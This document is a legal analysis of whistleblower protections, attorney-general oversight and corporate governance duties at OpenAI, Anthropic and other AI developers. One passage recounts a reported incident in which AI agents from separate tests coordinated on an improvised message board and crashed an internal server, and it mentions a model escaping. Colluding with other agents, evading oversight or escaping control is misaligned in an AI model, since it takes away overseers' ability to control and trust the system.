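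Lawyers would probably be the first to know about this kind of breach, and section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against someone who violates lawyer-client confidentiality. But the state needs a whistleblower less here than in the other cases, because a corporation has to file its charter amendments with Delaware and California could find them in the public record.

#### A departure from a voluntary framework

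Suppose OpenAI releases a model without the outside stress tests it promises in its Preparedness Framework. An engineer reports this to Bonta and knows of no other problem with the release.

On those facts, she has identified a violation of company policy but not of law. The plaintiff in *Blasdell v. Space Exploration Technologies* (2019), a California Court of Appeal case, made a similar complaint. He alleged that SpaceX had a culture of ignoring procedures and departing from test protocols, and he sued under section 1102.5 after the company fired him. His supervisors had described him to human resources as insubordinate and inefficient. An AI engineer who insists on following a written test procedure may well be described the same way, and her employer could later offer that description as its independent reason for firing her.

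Her case is stronger if OpenAI was still telling the public that it followed the framework. She would then be reporting a possible deception, and she could cite Bonta's lawsuit to show that her belief was reasonable. She would not have this argument if OpenAI had announced the change before it skipped the tests.

The employee's position would also improve if the same commitment appeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Breaking it would then violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 would apply in the ordinary way. But that framework contains no firm commitment to outside testing. SB 53 separately protects employees who manage the most serious safety risks at frontier AI developers, if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53.

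## What can stop such a report from being made or acted on?

Legal protection helps an engineer only if she has something to report and an official who will act on it. The OpenAI employees most likely to notice a safety problem rarely see the records that would prove a breach of the 2025 conditions, and whoever receives a report does not have to act on it.

### Where the report goes

Section 1102.7 of California's Labor Code requires the attorney general to run a whistleblower hotline. It takes calls about possible violations of statutes, rules and regulations, and about a company's breach of fiduciary duty to its "shareholders, investors, or employees". Section 1102.5, which protects whistleblowers from retaliation, does not mention fiduciary duty, so an OpenAI engineer could report such a breach to the hotline and have no clear protection if the company fired her for it. The hotline's list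 does not include a charity's duty to its mission.

The attorney general's office must refer each call to the appropriate authority "for review and possible investigation". It must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, but section 1102.7 does not cover confidentiality after that.

The office also has a complaint form for charities, which suits the 2025 conditions better because it goes to the staff who supervise the OpenAI Foundation. Most complaints about charities concern money, so an engineer writing about a safety test would need to explain how the test relates to the conditions, ideally by citing the paragraph of the California memorandum that she thinks OpenAI broke.

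Delaware does not appear to have an equivalent hotline or a form designed for reports about a charity's mission. Its Department of Justice takes complaints through its Consumer Protection Unit, and an employee can also write directly to Attorney General Jennings.

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, requires large developers to let the employees who manage the most serious safety risks report certain dangers anonymously inside the company. Developers must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, so a director who had received one could hardly claim not to have known about the problem. But SB 53 does not require OpenAI to send the reports to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

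### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticizing the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms, told most former employees that it would not enforce them, and promised not to take back anyone's vested shares. That July, whistleblowers complained to the federal securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

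OpenAI later published a Raising Concerns Policy, which gives employees internal ways to report problems and recognizes their right to go to government agencies. The company can change this policy, but section 1102.5 would still forbid it from adopting or enforcing any rule that stops employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the government.

If the engineer reports only a broken condition, OpenAI could argue that this ban does not help her and that her confidentiality agreement still applies. She could reply that courts often refuse to enforce contracts that would hide wrongdoing from the authorities. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017), a bank sued an internal auditor who had copied its records and gone to regulators. A federal judge in San Diego let him argue that public policy excused the breach, but he would have to justify taking the documents. An engineer who copied 20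 pages about one test could do that much more easily than one who downloaded all the safety team's files.

Confidentiality agreements can generally stop employees from giving technical secrets to journalists, advocacy groups or rival companies.

#### Trade secrets

Test results and security flaws may be trade secrets, which would normally let OpenAI sue an employee who disclosed them. A federal law, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, gives her immunity under both federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses them:

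- in confidence
- to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer
- solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law

A letter to Attorney General Bonta or Jennings could meet all three conditions, while a post on social media would fail the first two. "Violation of law" is broader than the wording of section 1102.5, so it may cover a breach of duties that court decisions impose on directors. It is less likely to cover a simple breach of contract.

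The immunity does not excuse unauthorized access, such as using a colleague's password to open the board's files. The immunity also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's employee took documents and gave them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset because it was not yet clear what the employee planned to do with them.

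More seriously, the immunity protects her from liability for disclosing a trade secret, but not from being fired. Section 1102.5 might not protect her from being fired either, because it exempts employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information". The engineer could argue that a disclosure permitted by federal law doesn't violate that confidentiality, but no court appears to have decided the point. Until one does, she would be safer if she described what went wrong and left out technical details that the state could later demand from OpenAI.

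#### Lawyers and privileged documents

California lawyers have an unusually strict duty to keep their clients' secrets. They may reveal a secret to prevent a crime that they reasonably believe is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, but not to expose a breach of a company's charter. A lawyer at OpenAI who saw directors violate the mission-only clause could report it to the board. If the board did nothing, she could resign, but she generally could not tell Bonta.

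An engineer has no such professional duty, but the company's lawyers may have written some of the documents she wants to send. Legal advice to OpenAI is privileged, and the privilege belongs to the company, so she cannot waive it. Sending privileged documents could also damage the state's case. In 2007 California's Supreme Court upheld the removal of lawyers from a lawsuit for using an opponent's confidential legal notes. But the privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so she can report that a model escaped on a certain day even if a company lawyer later wrote a memo about it.

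### Who would see a breach?

An engineer may know that a safety decision was bad without knowing the reasons for it. Not For Private Gain's chronology of the Hugging Face intrusion suggests how the information might have been divided. In May 2026, one OpenAI team noticed agents from separate tests communicating on an improvised message board, but nobody understood its significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

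Someone on the response team could have told Bonta that testing continued after a warning. She probably could not have told him whether any director heard the warning or whether anyone had argued that a pause would upset investors, and the mission-only clause depends on those facts.

| Person | What they would probably see | What might stop them from reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Test results, warnings and messages within the team | No access to the directors' reasons |
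| Employee who prepares board papers | What the directors received | Few people have access, so the company could easily guess the source |
| Executive | Discussions of launch dates, funding and risk | A large shareholding, and perhaps a part in the decision |
| Company lawyer | Minutes, the charter and the committee's contract | The duty to keep a client's secrets |
| Director | The discussion and the vote | Probably no protection under section 1102.5, and perhaps personal liability |

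The people who could prove a breach therefore have the strongest reasons to stay quiet. The engineer has also probably never seen the unpublished contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, so if her manager skipped the committee, she might not realize that this was a breach.

Even an incomplete report is useful because California has a right to that contract. The engineer could supply the date of a warning and the names of those who received it. Bonta's office could compare her account with the contract, then use its charity powers to demand the messages that would show what the directors knew. But if she also guessed at the directors' motives, OpenAI could say she had no reasonable basis for her accusation.

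### Alabama's demand for names

Alabama's investigation of OpenAI could make employees reluctant to raise concerns even inside the company. On 20 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office issued *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which ordered OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who had raised "any concern or complaint relating to the safety or security of any model testing" and to hand over all documents about those concerns.

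The request covers far more than the Hugging Face test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* notes that it has no date limit, so it would include a researcher who questioned a minor test years ago and has since left the company. OpenAI must supply each person's home or business address, phone number and email address.

The Alabama Attorney General was looking for violations of consumer law, and nothing suggests that he wanted to punish the people on the list. Employees who had warned about the tests would be obvious witnesses, because they could tell investigators whether OpenAI knew its safeguards were weak.

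But the list creates risks whatever Alabama intended. To comply, OpenAI would have to compile a single record of everyone who had complained. Many of them may have spoken only to a manager and never expected to deal with a government. The subpoena does not specify how Alabama will protect the names or who else may see them.

Its instructions increase the exposure. OpenAI may not black out parts of a document unless they are legally privileged, so it could not simply remove the names from a complaint. If it withholds a privileged document, it must still list the author and recipients, which could reveal who had taken a concern to the company's lawyers. The duty to respond also continues after the deadline, so OpenAI might have to add people who speak up later to its response.

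The Next Web described the subpoena as working together with the earlier letter in which the 15 states asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. That is a fair reading of what the states wanted, but the letter covered only whistleblowing that the law already protects.

The list could help some of the employees on it prove retaliation. They would usually have to show that OpenAI knew about their complaints, and OpenAI would struggle to deny knowing about a complaint it had reported to Alabama.

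OpenAI's answer was due on 14 September. Two days later, Katherine Robertson, the chief counsel leading the investigation, said Alabama "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). She did not say whether the names were among the missing items. There is no public sign that OpenAI has handed over the names or that Alabama has narrowed the request. OpenAI has grounds to object because none of the 16 requests mentions consumers in Alabama.

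A narrower demand could have produced much of the same evidence. Alabama could have asked for the complaints with the names removed, and then for the names of the few people whose testimony it needed. It could also have invited employees to contact its investigators confidentially.

### The attorney general's choice

No employee can force an attorney general to investigate or sue OpenAI. California courts are very reluctant to interfere with such decisions. In *City of Campbell v. Mosk* (1961), an appeals court refused to order the attorney general to let a city sue in the state's name over a neighboring city's annexation of land. The court would have intervened only for an extreme abuse of discretion.

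Bonta might have good reasons not to act on a report. The evidence could be weak, his lawyers could be busy with the case they have already filed, or a private warning to OpenAI might fix the problem sooner. The engineer might never learn why he didn't act, or whether anyone had read her report carefully.

She could send the same report to both states, because either attorney general can act without the other. Both will be in office for some time. In California, Bonta won a second term on 3 November 2026, with 63.6% of the early count (Daily Bruin, *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general*, 2026). In Delaware, Jennings won the Democratic nomination in September (Bouthier, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*, 2026), and Democrats then won every statewide office (Baker, *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*, 2026).

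The officials who negotiated the 2025 conditions can stay in office until January 2031. California's term limits prevent Bonta from running again in 2030, and his successor may care either less or more about the memorandum than he does. Because California has up to ten years to bring a charity claim, a report that Bonta sets aside in 2027 could still lead to a lawsuit under the next attorney general.

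Elections can also influence who investigates and how publicly. Robertson was the Republican nominee for Alabama attorney general while she led the state's OpenAI investigation and discussed it on national television. An employee thinking of coming forward might wonder how much attention their evidence would attract, though this does not make the investigation improper.

### Could federal law take the states' powers away?

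Congress could limit what any state attorney general does with a report about AI. A House draft released in June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would suspend some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as applying to laws "targeting the development of AI models". A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither proposal appeared to have become law by early December.

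In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that existing federal law or the Constitution overrides it.

Charity law would probably survive the House wording, because it applies to hospitals and museums as much as to AI companies. But OpenAI could argue that a state targets AI development when it uses charity law to stop a model's release. The outcome would depend on whether Congress clearly exempted generally applicable laws and on how a court viewed the order the state sought.

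*American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) suggests that the memorandum might survive a federal law that blocked other state claims. Customers had sued over changes to a frequent-flyer program, and a federal law barred states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices and services. The Supreme Court held that the federal law blocked the customers' claims under a state consumer fraud law but allowed their contract claims, because the airline had made those promises itself. If Congress used similar language for AI, California might lose its consumer protection claims against OpenAI and have to rely on the memorandum, which it has not yet used in court. OpenAI would reply that a promise negotiated with a state regulator is very different from a bargain with a customer.

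A federal law might displace SB 53 and its protections for safety staff, but it could also help employees. Section 1102.5 covers reports about violations of federal statutes, so if Congress imposed a safety duty on AI developers, an engineer in California who told Bonta about a breach of that duty would be reporting a clear violation of law. A breach of the 2025 conditions is not clearly a violation of law.

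## Do other AI developers carry comparable duties?

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer under a charity's control. Anthropic comes closest because, like OpenAI, it is a Delaware PBC and gives a body with no financial stake special power over its board. Google, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary corporations.

### Anthropic's mission

Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) noted. Later versions changed the ending to "the long term benefit of humanity". This is about as vague as OpenAI's mission, but "responsibly" also describes how the company should work, so a court would have slightly more basis for faulting a reckless release.

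Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes its directors' duty as the ordinary three-way balance. Anthropic does not appear to have an equivalent of OpenAI Group's mission-only clause, so its directors may weigh lost revenue against a safety delay.

Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that it raised a record $81.3 billion. Shareholders now need $2 million of stock to sue over the balancing requirement, or about 22,500 shares at that day's closing price.

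Some of the stockholders who could sue are also Anthropic's business partners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. Their shares generally carry no vote, but the right to sue under section 367 depends on outstanding shares, not votes. Google could therefore sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting a public benefit that Google's own directors have no duty to pursue. Google has little reason to sue, though, because it also sells computing capacity to Anthropic.

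### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee seats, and its trustees hold a single special share with no financial value. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted trustees who could weigh the public's interests without a stake in its profits. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal and choose new trustees themselves.

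The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The trust used to have more technical expertise. Its first trustees included Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September.

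The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's S-1 rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or setting strategy. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order a halt to a release, but Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the board to stop one, or replace directors who refused.

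Replacing enough directors could be difficult. The S-1 describes the trust-elected directors as a majority, but Ortutay (2026) explained in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust fills only three of the seven seats on its own. Other stockholders fill three more, and the founders have a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal of that director. Ortutay reported that the founders would probably control the committee.

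If the three directors the founders chose and the seventh director all wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous, the trust could replace its other three directors and still lose the vote four to three. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, likewise warned Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and that it used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's formal control of the board therefore allows a founder to help block the trust's choice for the deciding seat.

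### Who can overrule the trustees?

Anthropic has long described "failsafe" provisions that let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but for years it did not publish the required thresholds. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, from AI Lab Watch, found several in the 2024 charter, including one of 85% of the voting power.

Those thresholds are now out of date. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the charter in force in early October 2026 and found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. Its pseudonymous author concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

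The charter changed again with the listing, creating a single founders' share that belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining in that company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Employees other than the founders get a separate class of stock that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

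If he is right, the employees decide whether the trust can restrain the founders. They may know more about safety than outside investors do, but many of them own stock that could lose value if a product is delayed.

There is a reasonable case for letting someone overrule four people who answer to no voters and choose their own successors. A critic of a similar arrangement at Ben & Jerry's told Fortune (2026) that the company's independent board could do "whatever they wanted" to its parent company, Unilever, and was hard to remove. A guardian board can also lose a dispute when nobody has the legal power to overrule it. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

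### No charity for a state to supervise

Anthropic's trustees have a legal duty to follow the trust's purpose, but the public cannot enforce it. The trust is a purpose trust, which exists to carry out an aim and has no named beneficiaries. According to a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trust agreement lets Anthropic enforce the trust, as well as groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, so the trustees can be taken to court by the company they are supposed to watch.

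Attorney General Jennings could argue that a trust for "the long-term benefit of humanity" is charitable in substance, which would bring it under her authority. The obvious objection is that the trust exists to help a profit-making company balance its goals, including its stockholders' financial interests. No court appears to have considered the question.

Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. Even if the fund is legally a charity, supervising it would give a state little influence over the company's models, because the fund's shares carry no votes. The stake is large enough to meet the threshold for a suit over the directors' duty to balance interests, but the fund would need managers willing to sue the company that created it.

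California and Delaware can still investigate Anthropic under their consumer laws, as they can any company. But they have no agreement with Anthropic like the 2025 conditions, and they lack the leverage that produced those conditions. That leverage came from OpenAI's need to move a charity's assets into a new structure. Anthropic could list its shares without asking either attorney general to approve a change in a charity's control.

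### How xAI dropped the status

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, started in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had ended that status without announcing the change. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, in an earlier case that he later withdrew.

Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. SpaceX is an ordinary corporation, so the directors now in charge of xAI's models have no duty to balance a public benefit against shareholders' financial interests.

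This is only one case, and Delaware's rules did not apply to it. But a founder with enough votes can meet almost any threshold, and members of the public had no right to object in this case. At Anthropic, the founders alone would have the simple majority of stockholder votes that Delaware requires to give up PBC status, unless the charter requires more. The board would also have to agree, so the outcome would also depend on the trust's directors and the disputed seventh seat.

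### Google, Meta, Microsoft and newer companies

The charters of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft do not require directors to weigh a public mission, though the directors must obey the same safety statutes as everyone else. Google, now owned by Alphabet, put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but as Ortutay noted, the words did not bind the company.

Some newer developers chose the PBC form, including Inflection AI in 2022 and Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati started in 2025. Unless such a company adds something like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's special shares, few people can enforce its directors' duty to balance shareholder and public interests.

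### The same decision at three companies

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each built a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. At each company, the safety team asks for another month to test whether criminals could use the model against hospitals. Each board discusses the danger to patients, then approves the release because a delay would cost $50 million in sales, and records that reason in its minutes.

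| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision breach a mission duty? | Probably, under the mission-only clause, unless the directors saw the sales as a means to the mission | Probably not, because the directors balanced the three interests | No such duty exists |
| Who could sue over it? | California or Delaware, mainly through the Foundation, and perhaps a stockholder | Holders of $2 million of stock | Any stockholder who could show that the directors wronged the company |
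| What could follow? | An order to reconsider the release, though untested | Very little in court, but the trust could replace some directors | Possibly damages for the company, if the release hurt it and the directors acted in bad faith |
| Could an employee safely report the decision itself? | Only on an untested argument about charity law | Probably not, because the minutes suggest the directors complied | Probably not, because she could not point to a broken law |

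Of the three companies, only OpenAI has directors who have probably broken a rule about safety. Yet an OpenAI engineer who reported them would be only slightly better protected than an engineer at either of the others, because violating a charter is not the same as breaking the law. Engineers at all three would be safer reporting that their company had made a false statement to customers, since consumer law applies whatever a company's charter contains.

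Employees of Anthropic and Google have some extra protection because their companies have listed shares. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who tell a federal agency or a supervisor about suspected fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic engineer who knew a safety claim in the prospectus was false could use it. The act does not list state attorneys general among those who can receive such reports, so if she wrote to Bonta instead, she would rely on section 1102.5.

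### When rivals promise each other restraint

These differences matter more if developers agree to slow down together. Mowshowitz read the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would accept broader limits on the pace of development only if the whole industry did.

The three companies could publicly promise each other not to release a model with dangerous hacking abilities until outside testers have finished with it. Six months later, all three could break the promise, each because it fears losing customers.

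Bonta could use his charity powers to demand sworn testimony about why OpenAI's directors acted as they did, then argue that they had put investors' returns ahead of the mission. He would have no such powers over Anthropic, where the response would depend on the trustees and perhaps on a stockholder willing to sue. Google's directors would not have broken any duty to a mission. Bonta could accuse any of the companies of deceiving the public, but a promise made sincerely and later abandoned is not necessarily deceptive.

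State officials might therefore restrain only OpenAI, while its rivals released their models and took its customers. That would strengthen the directors' argument that delay lets more reckless competitors take the lead. OpenAI would also have a reason to insist on vague wording from the start, since the same commitment could hurt it more than its rivals.

Anthropic and Google would get more assurance from OpenAI than OpenAI would get from them. That assurance is still modest, because they could not enforce OpenAI's charter duties themselves and could only complain to Bonta.

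The companies could instead sign a contract that lets each sue the others. Antitrust law would be a serious obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products can look like an illegal agreement to limit output. The companies would probably want Congress or the antitrust authorities to approve the arrangement first. A court might also struggle to calculate damages for a company that waited while its rival did not.

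More simply, each company could write the same promise into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to publish. Breaking the promise would then violate a statute at all three companies, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and section 1102.5 would protect employees who reported it. A company could still back out by amending its framework, but it would have to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.
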